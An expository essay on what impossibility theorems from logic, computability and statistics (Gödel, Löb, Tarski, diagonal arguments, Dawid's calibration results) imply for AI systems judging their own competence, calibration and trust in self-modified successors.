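# What impossibility theorems imply for AI systems recognising their own competence limits

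## What would it mean for an AI system to recognise the limits of its competence?

An AI system recognises the limits of its competence to the extent that it can tell what it gets right from what it gets wrong, and act on the difference. This matters wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in medical diagnosis or in computer code that nobody will review. Since the 1930s, logicians, computer scientists and statisticians have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no method can do a stated job under stated conditions. Several of them concern systems that judge themselves, or problems that a given system cannot solve. These theorems do not all concern the same job, and each is narrower than the claim that no AI can know its own limits.

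### Four tasks

A hospital that uses a model to check chest X-rays for broken ribs might also want it to estimate how likely an answer of "no fracture" is to be right for a particular scan. This is self-assessment, a system's case-by-case estimate of whether it will be or was right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, distinguished two estimates that a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) can make. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question, estimated without reference to any particular answer. Only an estimate made in advance can keep a system from starting a task that it will fail. Training a model to make such estimates may change the ability it is learning to assess, a complication that *Capability Self-Assessment in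 Large Language Models* (2026) examines.

The hospital might instead want a guarantee that the model never misses a certain kind of fracture. A system that produces such a guarantee about itself performs self-certification. No number of good individual estimates is enough to establish the guarantee, because it has to cover scans that nobody has taken yet, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

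A system may also receive a scan that doesn't belong, such as one from a new type of machine or one of a dog. Statisticians call this an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a different source than the training data. Detecting such an input is different from being unsure of an answer, though the two are easy to confuse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs. A classifier can also be unsure how to label an input from the same source as its training data, such as a photograph showing several objects at once.

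The fourth, the average error rate, is the easiest to find. If radiologists check the model's readings of 1,000 scans picked at random from the hospital's intake and find 120 wrong, the error rate is 12%, give or take two percentage points. This estimate does not depend on how the model works or require the model to have any self-knowledge. But it does not show which future readings will be wrong, and the rate may differ at another hospital.

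### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

One common measure of self-assessment is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it formally for a predictor *p*: for every value *v* that *p* outputs, the average outcome among the cases with *p(x)* = *v* equals *v*. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Another calibrated forecaster could give 30% for one of the same days, because each forecaster's percentages are checked against a different group of days. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of cases and does not show whether 60% was the right figure for a particular day.

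Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and each get seven right.

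| System | Stated confidence and results | Average confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten (7 right) | 70% | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five (4 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 70% | Yes | 0.62 |
| C | 95% on seven (all right), 90% on three (all wrong) | 93.5% | No | 1.00 |

System B's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of its seven right answers with each of its three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs, the wrong answer in three, and the two tie in ten. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62. B's percentages match its accuracy exactly, but they are of little use for picking out its errors.

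System A is even worse. It always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists among the ways to cheat at calibration. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on common calibration measures, a forecaster who always predicts the overall average gets a lower error than one who reports the true probability of each case. A good calibration score by itself is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict its own errors.

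C is badly overconfident, but a user who accepts only its answers above 92% gets seven right answers and no wrong ones. Its fault is also easier to fix, because rescaling the numbers while keeping their order can correct the calibration without changing the AUROC. Rescaling can't help A, because its ten numbers are all the same. Real models often have C's fault in a milder form. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out physical tasks step by step, and had them judge their own progress. They were generally overconfident, yet their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. In some datasets that *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined, a model had A's fault, giving much the same confidence to its right and wrong answers.

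In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) show that a model can improve at one of the two abilities without improving at the other. They offered language models nine coding contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. The model could already rank the tasks to some degree, and it learned a stricter cutoff for accepting them.

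An AI system draws a line around its competence by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for getting language models to abstain. In the extreme case, the system is error-free, meaning that it may abstain but never gives a wrong answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call such a system "accurate", while other papers use "reliable" or "trustworthy". Under their definition, if a system answers partly at random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct. They distinguish this property from trust, which they define as people's assumption that the system has it. A system may therefore be error-free although nobody can show it, and people may trust a system that is not error-free. A system that always abstains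 is also error-free, so any interesting theorem about error-free systems must require something more of them, such as solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

A diagonal argument is a proof that uses a description of a system to build a case on which that system must fail. The simplest version lists every possible question-answering program, *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and every possible question, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Both lists exist because programs and questions are finite strings of symbols. The proof then defines the answer key so that the correct answer to *s*₀ differs from *h*₀'s output, the correct answer to *s*₁ differs from *h*₁'s output, and so on down the diagonal. Every program therefore gets at least one question wrong, though not necessarily the same one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses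 this construction to argue that hallucination, a plausible but false output of a language model, is inevitable.

The construction proves that every system fails on some input, but not that any single input defeats every system. Program *h*₅ fails on *s*₅, but *h*₆ may answer *s*₅ correctly. No ordinary yes-or-no question can defeat every program, because if the correct answer is "yes", a program that always outputs "yes" gets it right, and likewise for "no". However, no program can reproduce the whole answer key, because that program would be somewhere on the list and would disagree with the key at its own place. The proof does not establish whether the questions people ask AI systems have an uncomputable answer key of this kind.

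A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a strong version of the diagonal result, that there is a single answer key on which every computable language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, for any answer key, enough correct training data from the same source as the test questions can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. For example, suppose each whole number *i* (0, 1, 2, ...) turns up with probability (1/2)^(*i*+1). The infinitely many numbers from *m* upward then have a total probability of (1/2)^*m*, which is about one in a million when *m* = 20.

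The positive theorem does not offer a practical method, because its proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. The theorem does show that diagonal arguments cannot explain why actual models err as often as they do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" on the basis of such arguments, but a worst-case result proves only that some failing case exists, not that failures are frequent.

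A theorem's implications also depend on the information and computing resources it assumes the system has. The cat-and-dog classifier cannot be expected to spot airplanes, because its training gave it no reason to learn what separates animals from aircraft, but it might do better if trained with well-chosen examples of other things. The diagonal construction applies even to programs with unlimited time and memory, so faster hardware does not get around it, whereas a theorem about what a system can do with a fixed amount of time and memory may no longer apply when the system has more.

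The answer also depends on what counts as success. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives as an example the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", and counts silence or refusal as failure, so no system can succeed. Panigrahy and Sharan let the system abstain without penalty, but there is then a problem that a person can solve and the system cannot.

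### A question that one system cannot answer

A small example illustrates all of this. Suppose we ask a system, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and let it reply "yes", reply "no" or abstain.

Suppose an AI system is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the correct answer was "yes". If it abstains, the correct answer is "no". An onlooker can say so, but the system can't, because giving that answer would make it false.

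The puzzle is old. Bogomolny's *An Impossible Machine* quotes a version by the logician Raymond Smullyan and includes a reader's objection that one can reply in a longer sentence, such as "My answer is 'no'". This works only by enlarging the set of permitted replies.

In one sense, the system has recognised its limit by abstaining. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, imagines a person in this position, with a "yes" button and a "no" button, who knows that the answer is "no" but has no way to convey it. McCullough then replaces the buttons with probes that read the person's beliefs directly from the brain and flash a "yes" light or a "no" light. The question becomes "Will the 'no' light flash?" Suppose the person assumes that their beliefs are sound. They reason that a belief in "no" would be false, because it would make the "no" light flash, so they will not hold that belief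 and the "no" light will not flash. But that conclusion is itself the belief "no", so the light flashes and the person is wrong. The mistake came from assuming their own soundness, and McCullough stresses that thinking harder would not have helped.

The onlooker is no cleverer than the person with the probes, and would have the same trouble with a question about the onlooker's own beliefs. To answer before the system replies, the onlooker must also assume that the system makes no errors and so will avoid both wrong replies. Gödel's and Löb's theorems about formal proof involve the same pattern, in which an outsider who assumes a system is sound can conclude something that the system cannot. A closely related pattern underlies Turing's halting problem, which concerns whether programs finish running.

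### Where the theorems come from

Those results belong to logic and to computability theory, the study of what programs can do in principle. Others come from statistics and learning theory, which study what conclusions a finite set of examples can support. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results and conjectures that bear on AI and sorts them by mechanism. Limits of deduction concern perfect certainty, and most of their proofs are diagonal arguments. Limits of induction arise because many models fit the same finite data. Indistinguishability means that different causes produce identical observations, so even unlimited data cannot separate them. Trade-offs are sets of desirable properties that cannot all hold together, and intractability covers problems that would take too much time or memory to solve. The survey marks several entries as unproven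 and finds that some theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

One of the survey's own additions is a theorem of "limited self-awareness", which it supports with a proof sketch. It defines an agent as aware of a process if the agent observes the process and models it predictively. A process aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which would exceed any finite budget, so every agent contains some process it is unaware of. Even if the argument holds, it has little bearing on competence. The X-ray model could have no model of its own inner workings and still give high confidence to its right readings and low confidence to its wrong ones.

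The survey's general conclusion matters more. It is that limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety, while probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The lack of full guarantees bears on self-certification. The claim that probabilistic guarantees are attainable is a broad judgement, not a theorem, and whether it holds for single answers or unfamiliar inputs depends on what a system may assume about where its next question comes from. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how high a probability would be enough, but give no figure.

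## Can a reasoner prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Logicians have studied self-certification in mathematical proof, where it ought to be easiest. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, and a program can check each derivation line by line. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers and allow proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. A reasoner that asserted only what a sound system proves, and abstained otherwise, would make no errors, and a proof of soundness would certify this for every future answer.

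To try to prove that its own reasoning is sound, a system needs a way to describe its own proofs. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this by assigning a number to every formula and every derivation, which turns claims about proofs into claims about arithmetic. For a system S and a statement P, the symbol □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of P in S". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that □P is a sentence S can use in its own proofs, whereas "S proves P" is a statement about S made from outside it. The theorems below depend on this distinction.

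### Gödel, Tarski and Löb

The sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses the consistency of S. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), S does not prove this sentence if S is consistent, contains at least the arithmetic of PA, and has axioms that a program could list. All three conditions matter. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. Without the listing condition, the axioms could include every truth of arithmetic, but then no program could check a proof. Dan Willard has constructed systems with weaker arithmetic that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

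Soundness is harder to express than consistency because of a theorem by Alfred Tarski. As *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it, no formula True(*x*) in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the true sentences of that language. If there were one, the language would contain a sentence T equivalent to "T is not true", and T would be true exactly when it was not. A reasoner confined to that language therefore cannot write "everything I prove is true" as one sentence. But provability can be defined in arithmetic, because checking a proof is a calculation, so the reasoner can write a separate sentence □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for each P.

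Martin Löb's theorem (1955) settles which of these separate sentences S can prove. If S proves □P → P, then S already proves P. The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for every system that meets Gödel's conditions:

- Necessitation: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- Distribution: S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A yields a proof of B.
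- Positive introspection: S proves □A → □□A, because S can verify that a proof is a proof.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's coding always provides such a sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the derivation in twelve lines, shortened here to eight. Suppose S proves □P → P.

1. S proves L → (□L → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
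2. By necessitation, S proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. By distribution, used twice, S proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By positive introspection, S proves □L → □□L, and so it proves □L → □P.
5. Since S proves □P → P by assumption, it proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
7. By necessitation, S proves □L.
8. From □L and □L → P, S proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the consistency sentence. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this sentence would also prove 0 = 1.

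PA proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", even though this sentence is true because 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof. PA gives this assurance only for statements it proves, so the assurance is no help with a statement that is still unsettled. Ahrenbach notes that Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners "modest", meaning that they are confident in the particular beliefs they have proofs for but not in their beliefs in general.

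The theorem also has a constructive use. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a two-player game in which each player may cooperate or defect. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the two programs cooperate. The circularity is harmless because a proof of P causes P to come true, whereas a proof that a bridge will hold has no effect on the bridge.

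Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the problem remains for real programs, which can search only for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖ for "has a proof of length at most *k*", and let φ(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. If S proves □ₖφ(*k*) → φ(*k*) for all large *k*, then for every large enough *k*, φ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k*. Critch assumed that S can check a proof internally in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound is enough. How large *k* must be for two actual programs is still an open problem on Levine's list.

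### The Löbian obstacle

Being unable to prove the consistency of PA within PA is a familiar inconvenience for mathematicians, but it matters more for an agent that may act only on what it can prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which came out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

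Suppose that a program M₁ controls the gate of a dam and may open it only after proving in S that opening it then is safe. M₁ considers handing over to M₂, a faster program that uses the same S and obeys the same rule. M₁ has M₂'s full source code, so it can prove that M₂ will open the gate at time *t* only if S proves "opening the gate at *t* is safe". But to approve M₂, M₁ must prove that whenever M₂ opens the gate, opening it *is* safe. That step requires □A → A for every sentence A of the form "opening the gate at *t* is safe". By Löb's theorem, S proves all of these only if it already proves that opening the gate is safe at every time, which would make a controller unnecessary.

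M₁ could instead work out in advance everything that M₂ will do, but then it gains nothing from M₂'s speed. An agent therefore needs to be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the "Vingean Principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The trust has to come from abstract knowledge of how the successor reasons. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) lists this problem, under the name Vingean reflection, as one part of designing a highly reliable agent. The problem arises even if M₁ never builds a successor, because the M₁ of tomorrow is also a program that reasons in S. More generally, an agent that is part of the world it reasons about must also reason about itself (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*).

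*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) separates four forms of the problem. Each involves a machine M that is allowed to take some action once it has proved a statement A.

In "naturalistic trust", M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows □A but still cannot infer A, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. In "reflective trust", M has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out. M's designers deal with both cases by changing the rules to let M act on □A as well as on A.

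That change is not enough for the other two. In "disjunctive trust", M proves "either A is true or A is provable". Either one should permit the action, but M can't determine which one holds and has proved neither. In "reflectively coherent trust", the permission depends on a general statement, "A(*n*) for every number *n*". M has proved that each instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but it still needs to conclude that A(*n*) always holds.

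Weaver shows that no consistent system of Gödel's kind can always draw this last conclusion. Let A(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". S can prove that every instance is provable. If *n* does not encode such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can prove A(*n*) by carrying out the calculation. If *n* does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*n*). If S could then conclude "A(*n*) for every *n*", it would have proved its own consistency.

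### Trusting a weaker successor

The simplest workaround is for each agent to build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let PA₁ be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", PA₂ be PA₁ with the extra axiom "PA₁ is consistent", and so on. An agent that reasons in PA₁₀ can prove that PA₉ is consistent, which is enough for it to trust PA₉'s proofs of claims of the form "this never happens". If such a claim were false, a finite calculation would find an exception. PA₉ could prove the result of that calculation, so if it also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent.

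The drawback is that each handover uses up an axiom. After ten handovers the successor reasons in plain PA, and any further handover requires dropping some of PA's induction axioms. That may be acceptable for a system that will be replaced ten times, but it does the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to do, which is to build successors that reason better.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which an endless line of agents each justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen strength. Weaver calls them clever but "nonstandard", and offers a similar one. Its axioms give each agent a counter one lower than the previous agent's, but never fix the counter's value. Any finite part of this description can be satisfied by starting from a large enough number. The ordinary whole numbers do not descend forever, however, so the full axiom system cannot be literally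 true of them.

Endless trust also leads to the procrastination paradox. In this thought experiment, there is a new agent every day, forever, and each must make sure that some agent eventually presses a button. Monday's agent trusts its successor, so it reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or make sure that a later agent does. It concludes that it need not act. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button, although each agent has "proved" that somebody will. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the fault to a sequence of logical systems in which each asserts that the next is sound. It also shows that the paradox persists when agents can consult an oracle about the probable behaviour of programs, including themselves.

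Readers of that post disputed whether this is a real problem. One pointed out that the reasoning has an inductive step but no starting point, so it fails if the line of agents ends or the agents count down towards an end. Another doubted that anyone should demand correct answers in infinite situations, which seem unlikely to occur. The reply was that people see at once that the button has to be pressed now, even in the infinite case, and that a theory of reasoning should capture how they see this. The critics seem right about machines with a deadline, but the paradox rules out a tempting design in which an agent treats having a trustworthy successor as equivalent to getting the job done.

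### Checking each derivation separately

Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he replaces the single consistency sentence with an infinite series of sentences, one for each derivation D: "D does not end in a contradiction". A selector proof of such a series consists of a procedure that constructs a proof of each sentence and a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov gives a selector proof of the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) that uses only the resources of PA.

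Tarski's theorem shows that PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but PA can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, and his argument uses these partial definitions. A derivation is finite, so one of these definitions covers every formula in it. By that definition, every line of the derivation is true and 0 = 1 is not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the result to ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, and many related systems. The paper's procedure identifies the finitely many axioms that a given derivation uses and proves that they are consistent, which shows that the derivation contains no contradiction.

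The series is weaker than the single sentence because of what "for every *x*" means in PA. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain infinite, "non-standard" numbers alongside the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, though nobody could write that proof down. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, meant only real, finite derivations. On this view, Gödel's mathematics is correct, but PA can still verify its own consistency. Artemov adds that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

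However, it removes very little for the agent at the dam. Artemov himself proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. Given a particular derivation, M₁ can prove that it contains no contradiction, but M₁ needs a guarantee that also covers derivations M₂ has yet to produce. Weaver showed that the step from "for each derivation I can prove that it is harmless" to "every derivation is harmless" is unavailable. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, measures the difference on a scale of infinite numbers that logicians use to rank the strength of proofs. Ordinary proofs in PA correspond to all the levels below one called ε₀, and selector proofs reach ε₀ but go no higher.

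An older objection applies to any attempt by a system to prove its own reasoning sound. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so an internal proof would be worthless as evidence. The problem is worse for the consistency sentence, because by Gödel's theorem, if a system of this kind proves that sentence, it is inconsistent. Finding such a proof would therefore be a reason to stop using the system.

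Artemov replies that conviction comes from the informal mathematical argument, which would contain a mistake if the system were inconsistent. Formalising it in PA only confirms that it makes no assumptions beyond PA's own. He also sees an advantage in having a single finite certificate that an independent program can check. His point about the informal argument is sound, although someone who doubts PA's induction axioms has no reason to accept an argument that uses them. The certificate is weaker evidence than it appears, because Weaver's two-case argument (*n* either does not encode a contradiction or makes everything provable) also yields a selector proof of consistency in every system that contains PA, including the inconsistent ones. A checker that confirmed only that each step follows the rules would therefore pass an inconsistent system's certificate too.

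The Löbian obstacle remains despite this objection. M₁ needs □A → A as a working step so that it can use results it did not derive itself, and it lacks that step whether or not anyone would find a consistency proof convincing. Designers can partly remedy this by fixing a limit on proof length in advance. For any one derivation, PA proves that if it is a proof of A, then A. There are only finitely many derivations of up to, say, a million symbols, so in principle PA can prove this for all of them together. Proving it by listing them takes time that grows exponentially with the limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly, accepts a similar restriction and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

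### Changing the logic

Löb's proof uses all its conditions, so the theorem may not hold in a logic that lacks one of them. Ahrenbach examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has "what the agent knows is true" as an axiom. This axiom is the assumption of Löb's theorem, applied to every statement, so if the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, it knows everything, true or false. The standard logic of belief, KD45, also fails, because its axiom that beliefs are consistent leads to belief in a contradiction.

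Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, so in his logics an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. A further axiom ties belief to evidence by allowing the agent to believe a statement only if, as far as it can tell, it might know the statement. Löb's theorem can then no longer be derived.

Dropping positive introspection is not enough for a logic of knowledge. Consider the sentence N, "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, because whatever is known is true, so the agent would not know N. Hence the agent does not know N. This is N itself, so the logic has proved N, and by necessitation the agent knows N, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague described this argument in 1960 as the paradox of the knower, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they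 keep both necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, so the paradox still applies to them. It does not apply to his treatment of belief, where the agent may be wrong. Even for belief, though, dropping positive introspection does not help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system like PA, because such a system can check its own proofs and so positive introspection holds regardless of the design.

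Weaver instead adds a new notion, "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. An axiom lets the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom lets it infer A from "A is assertible". The logic also omits the rule that, for every statement about assertibility, either it or its negation holds. If either were restored, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction. Without them, the extended system can prove, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too, which resolves all four paradoxes.

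The system certifies that its theorems are assertible but never that they are true, because it has no step from "A is assertible" back to A. The designers decide to treat assertible statements as true when they write the rule for action, so they need to be right about the axioms. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the extended one never certifies a false statement of arithmetic. But he also gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent if PA is, yet its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

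### Agents that weigh probabilities

All of these agents act only on proof. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about the situation. Their main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it does not know in advance what its later choices will be.

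The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and outcomes can depend on what the agent does but not on how it thinks. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it. They present their results as sketches. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the last assumption. An error in the agent's estimate of how good its best choice will be can increase its preference for modifying itself by at most the size of the error, and under further conditions the error averages out to zero as the agent learns.

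These theorems do not establish that the agent's reasoning is sound. The agent evaluates its future choices with the same probabilities it uses to make them, so an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong may be just as willing to leave itself unchanged.

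## Can a system that reasons in probabilities trust its own forecasts?

By Löb's theorem, a system that asserts only what it can prove cannot also prove that its proofs are trustworthy in general. A system that obeys the laws of probability has the opposite problem, because it must be certain that its forecasts will turn out calibrated, however poorly calibrated they have been so far.

### Certain of being calibrated

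Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every evening for the next day and then sees what happens. The forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, which means starting with one probability distribution over all possible weather histories and calculating each forecast from it, given everything seen so far. A critic picks days on which to check the forecasts, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one, using only what is known the evening before. Dawid proves that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that, if the critic picks infinitely many days, the gap between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on those days shrinks to zero.

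The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. A rainy day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, and the error is this number minus the forecast. The forecaster expects an error of zero every day, because the forecast is the expected outcome. Dawid divides the error on the *n*th checked day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of this total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.41, so the total converges to a finite value by a standard theorem about fair games. This implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

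A coherent forecaster remains certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, whatever its track record. Suppose that each day it names a temperature and gives a 50% chance that the next day's maximum will be higher. It must treat the results as independent flips of a fair coin. If the maximum is higher than the named temperature on 80% of days over many years, the forecaster must attribute this to chance and still give 50% for the next day. Each forecast already takes the whole record into account, so correcting it for past miscalibration would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information.

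Dawid found this hard to accept. It conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the principle that one should not give probability zero to something that might happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard when its predictions fail. He admitted that such revisions are incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence requires only internal consistency, so a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane added that no finite run of weather can contradict a claim about an infinite limit.

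### An opponent who controls the weather

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, but he thought it possible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out by imagining weather in which the true chance of rain always differs from the forecast. For instance, it rains with probability 30% after a forecast of 70%.

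Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a simpler opponent, who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Forecasts below 50% are then too low by more than 50 percentage points, and all other forecasts are too high by at least 50 points. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and the forecaster is not calibrated on it.

A forecaster could use a formula that Dawid gives as an example, in which the probability of rain after *r* rainy days out of *n* is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

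| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

The forecasts approach 50% and half of the days are rainy, so a rough check finds nothing wrong. But it is always dry after a forecast of exactly 50% and always rainy after a lower one.

This is a diagonal argument, and a different forecaster could predict the alternating weather in the table perfectly. Belot reports a stronger result by Mark Schervish, that a single sequence can defeat every computable forecasting method. Neither result contradicts Dawid's theorem, because a Bayesian forecaster gives the opponent's sequence probability zero. The forecaster gave each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half, so it gave the first twenty days together a probability of less than one in a million.

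### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can escape the opponent by randomising. Suppose the forecaster flips a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent may know this, but must fix the weather before the coin lands. In the long run, it then rains about equally often after each forecast. If it rains on half of the days, both forecasts are off by only about one percentage point, and if it rains more often, the forecaster moves to higher numbers. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a later algorithm that randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts, so the opponent is uncertain only about the last digit. Randomising still fails if the opponent sees the chosen number before fixing the weather.

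Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that such a strategy exists. The forecaster plays for a fixed number of days and chooses each forecast from 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. The forecaster's loss is a calibration score, which is the squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days. If the opponent had to announce in advance the odds of every possible weather sequence, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. With enough days, the expected score would be at most about 1/*k*. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player in a finite game of pure conflict loses nothing by committing to a strategy first, provided both players may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that does equally well without any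 announcement, whatever the weather.

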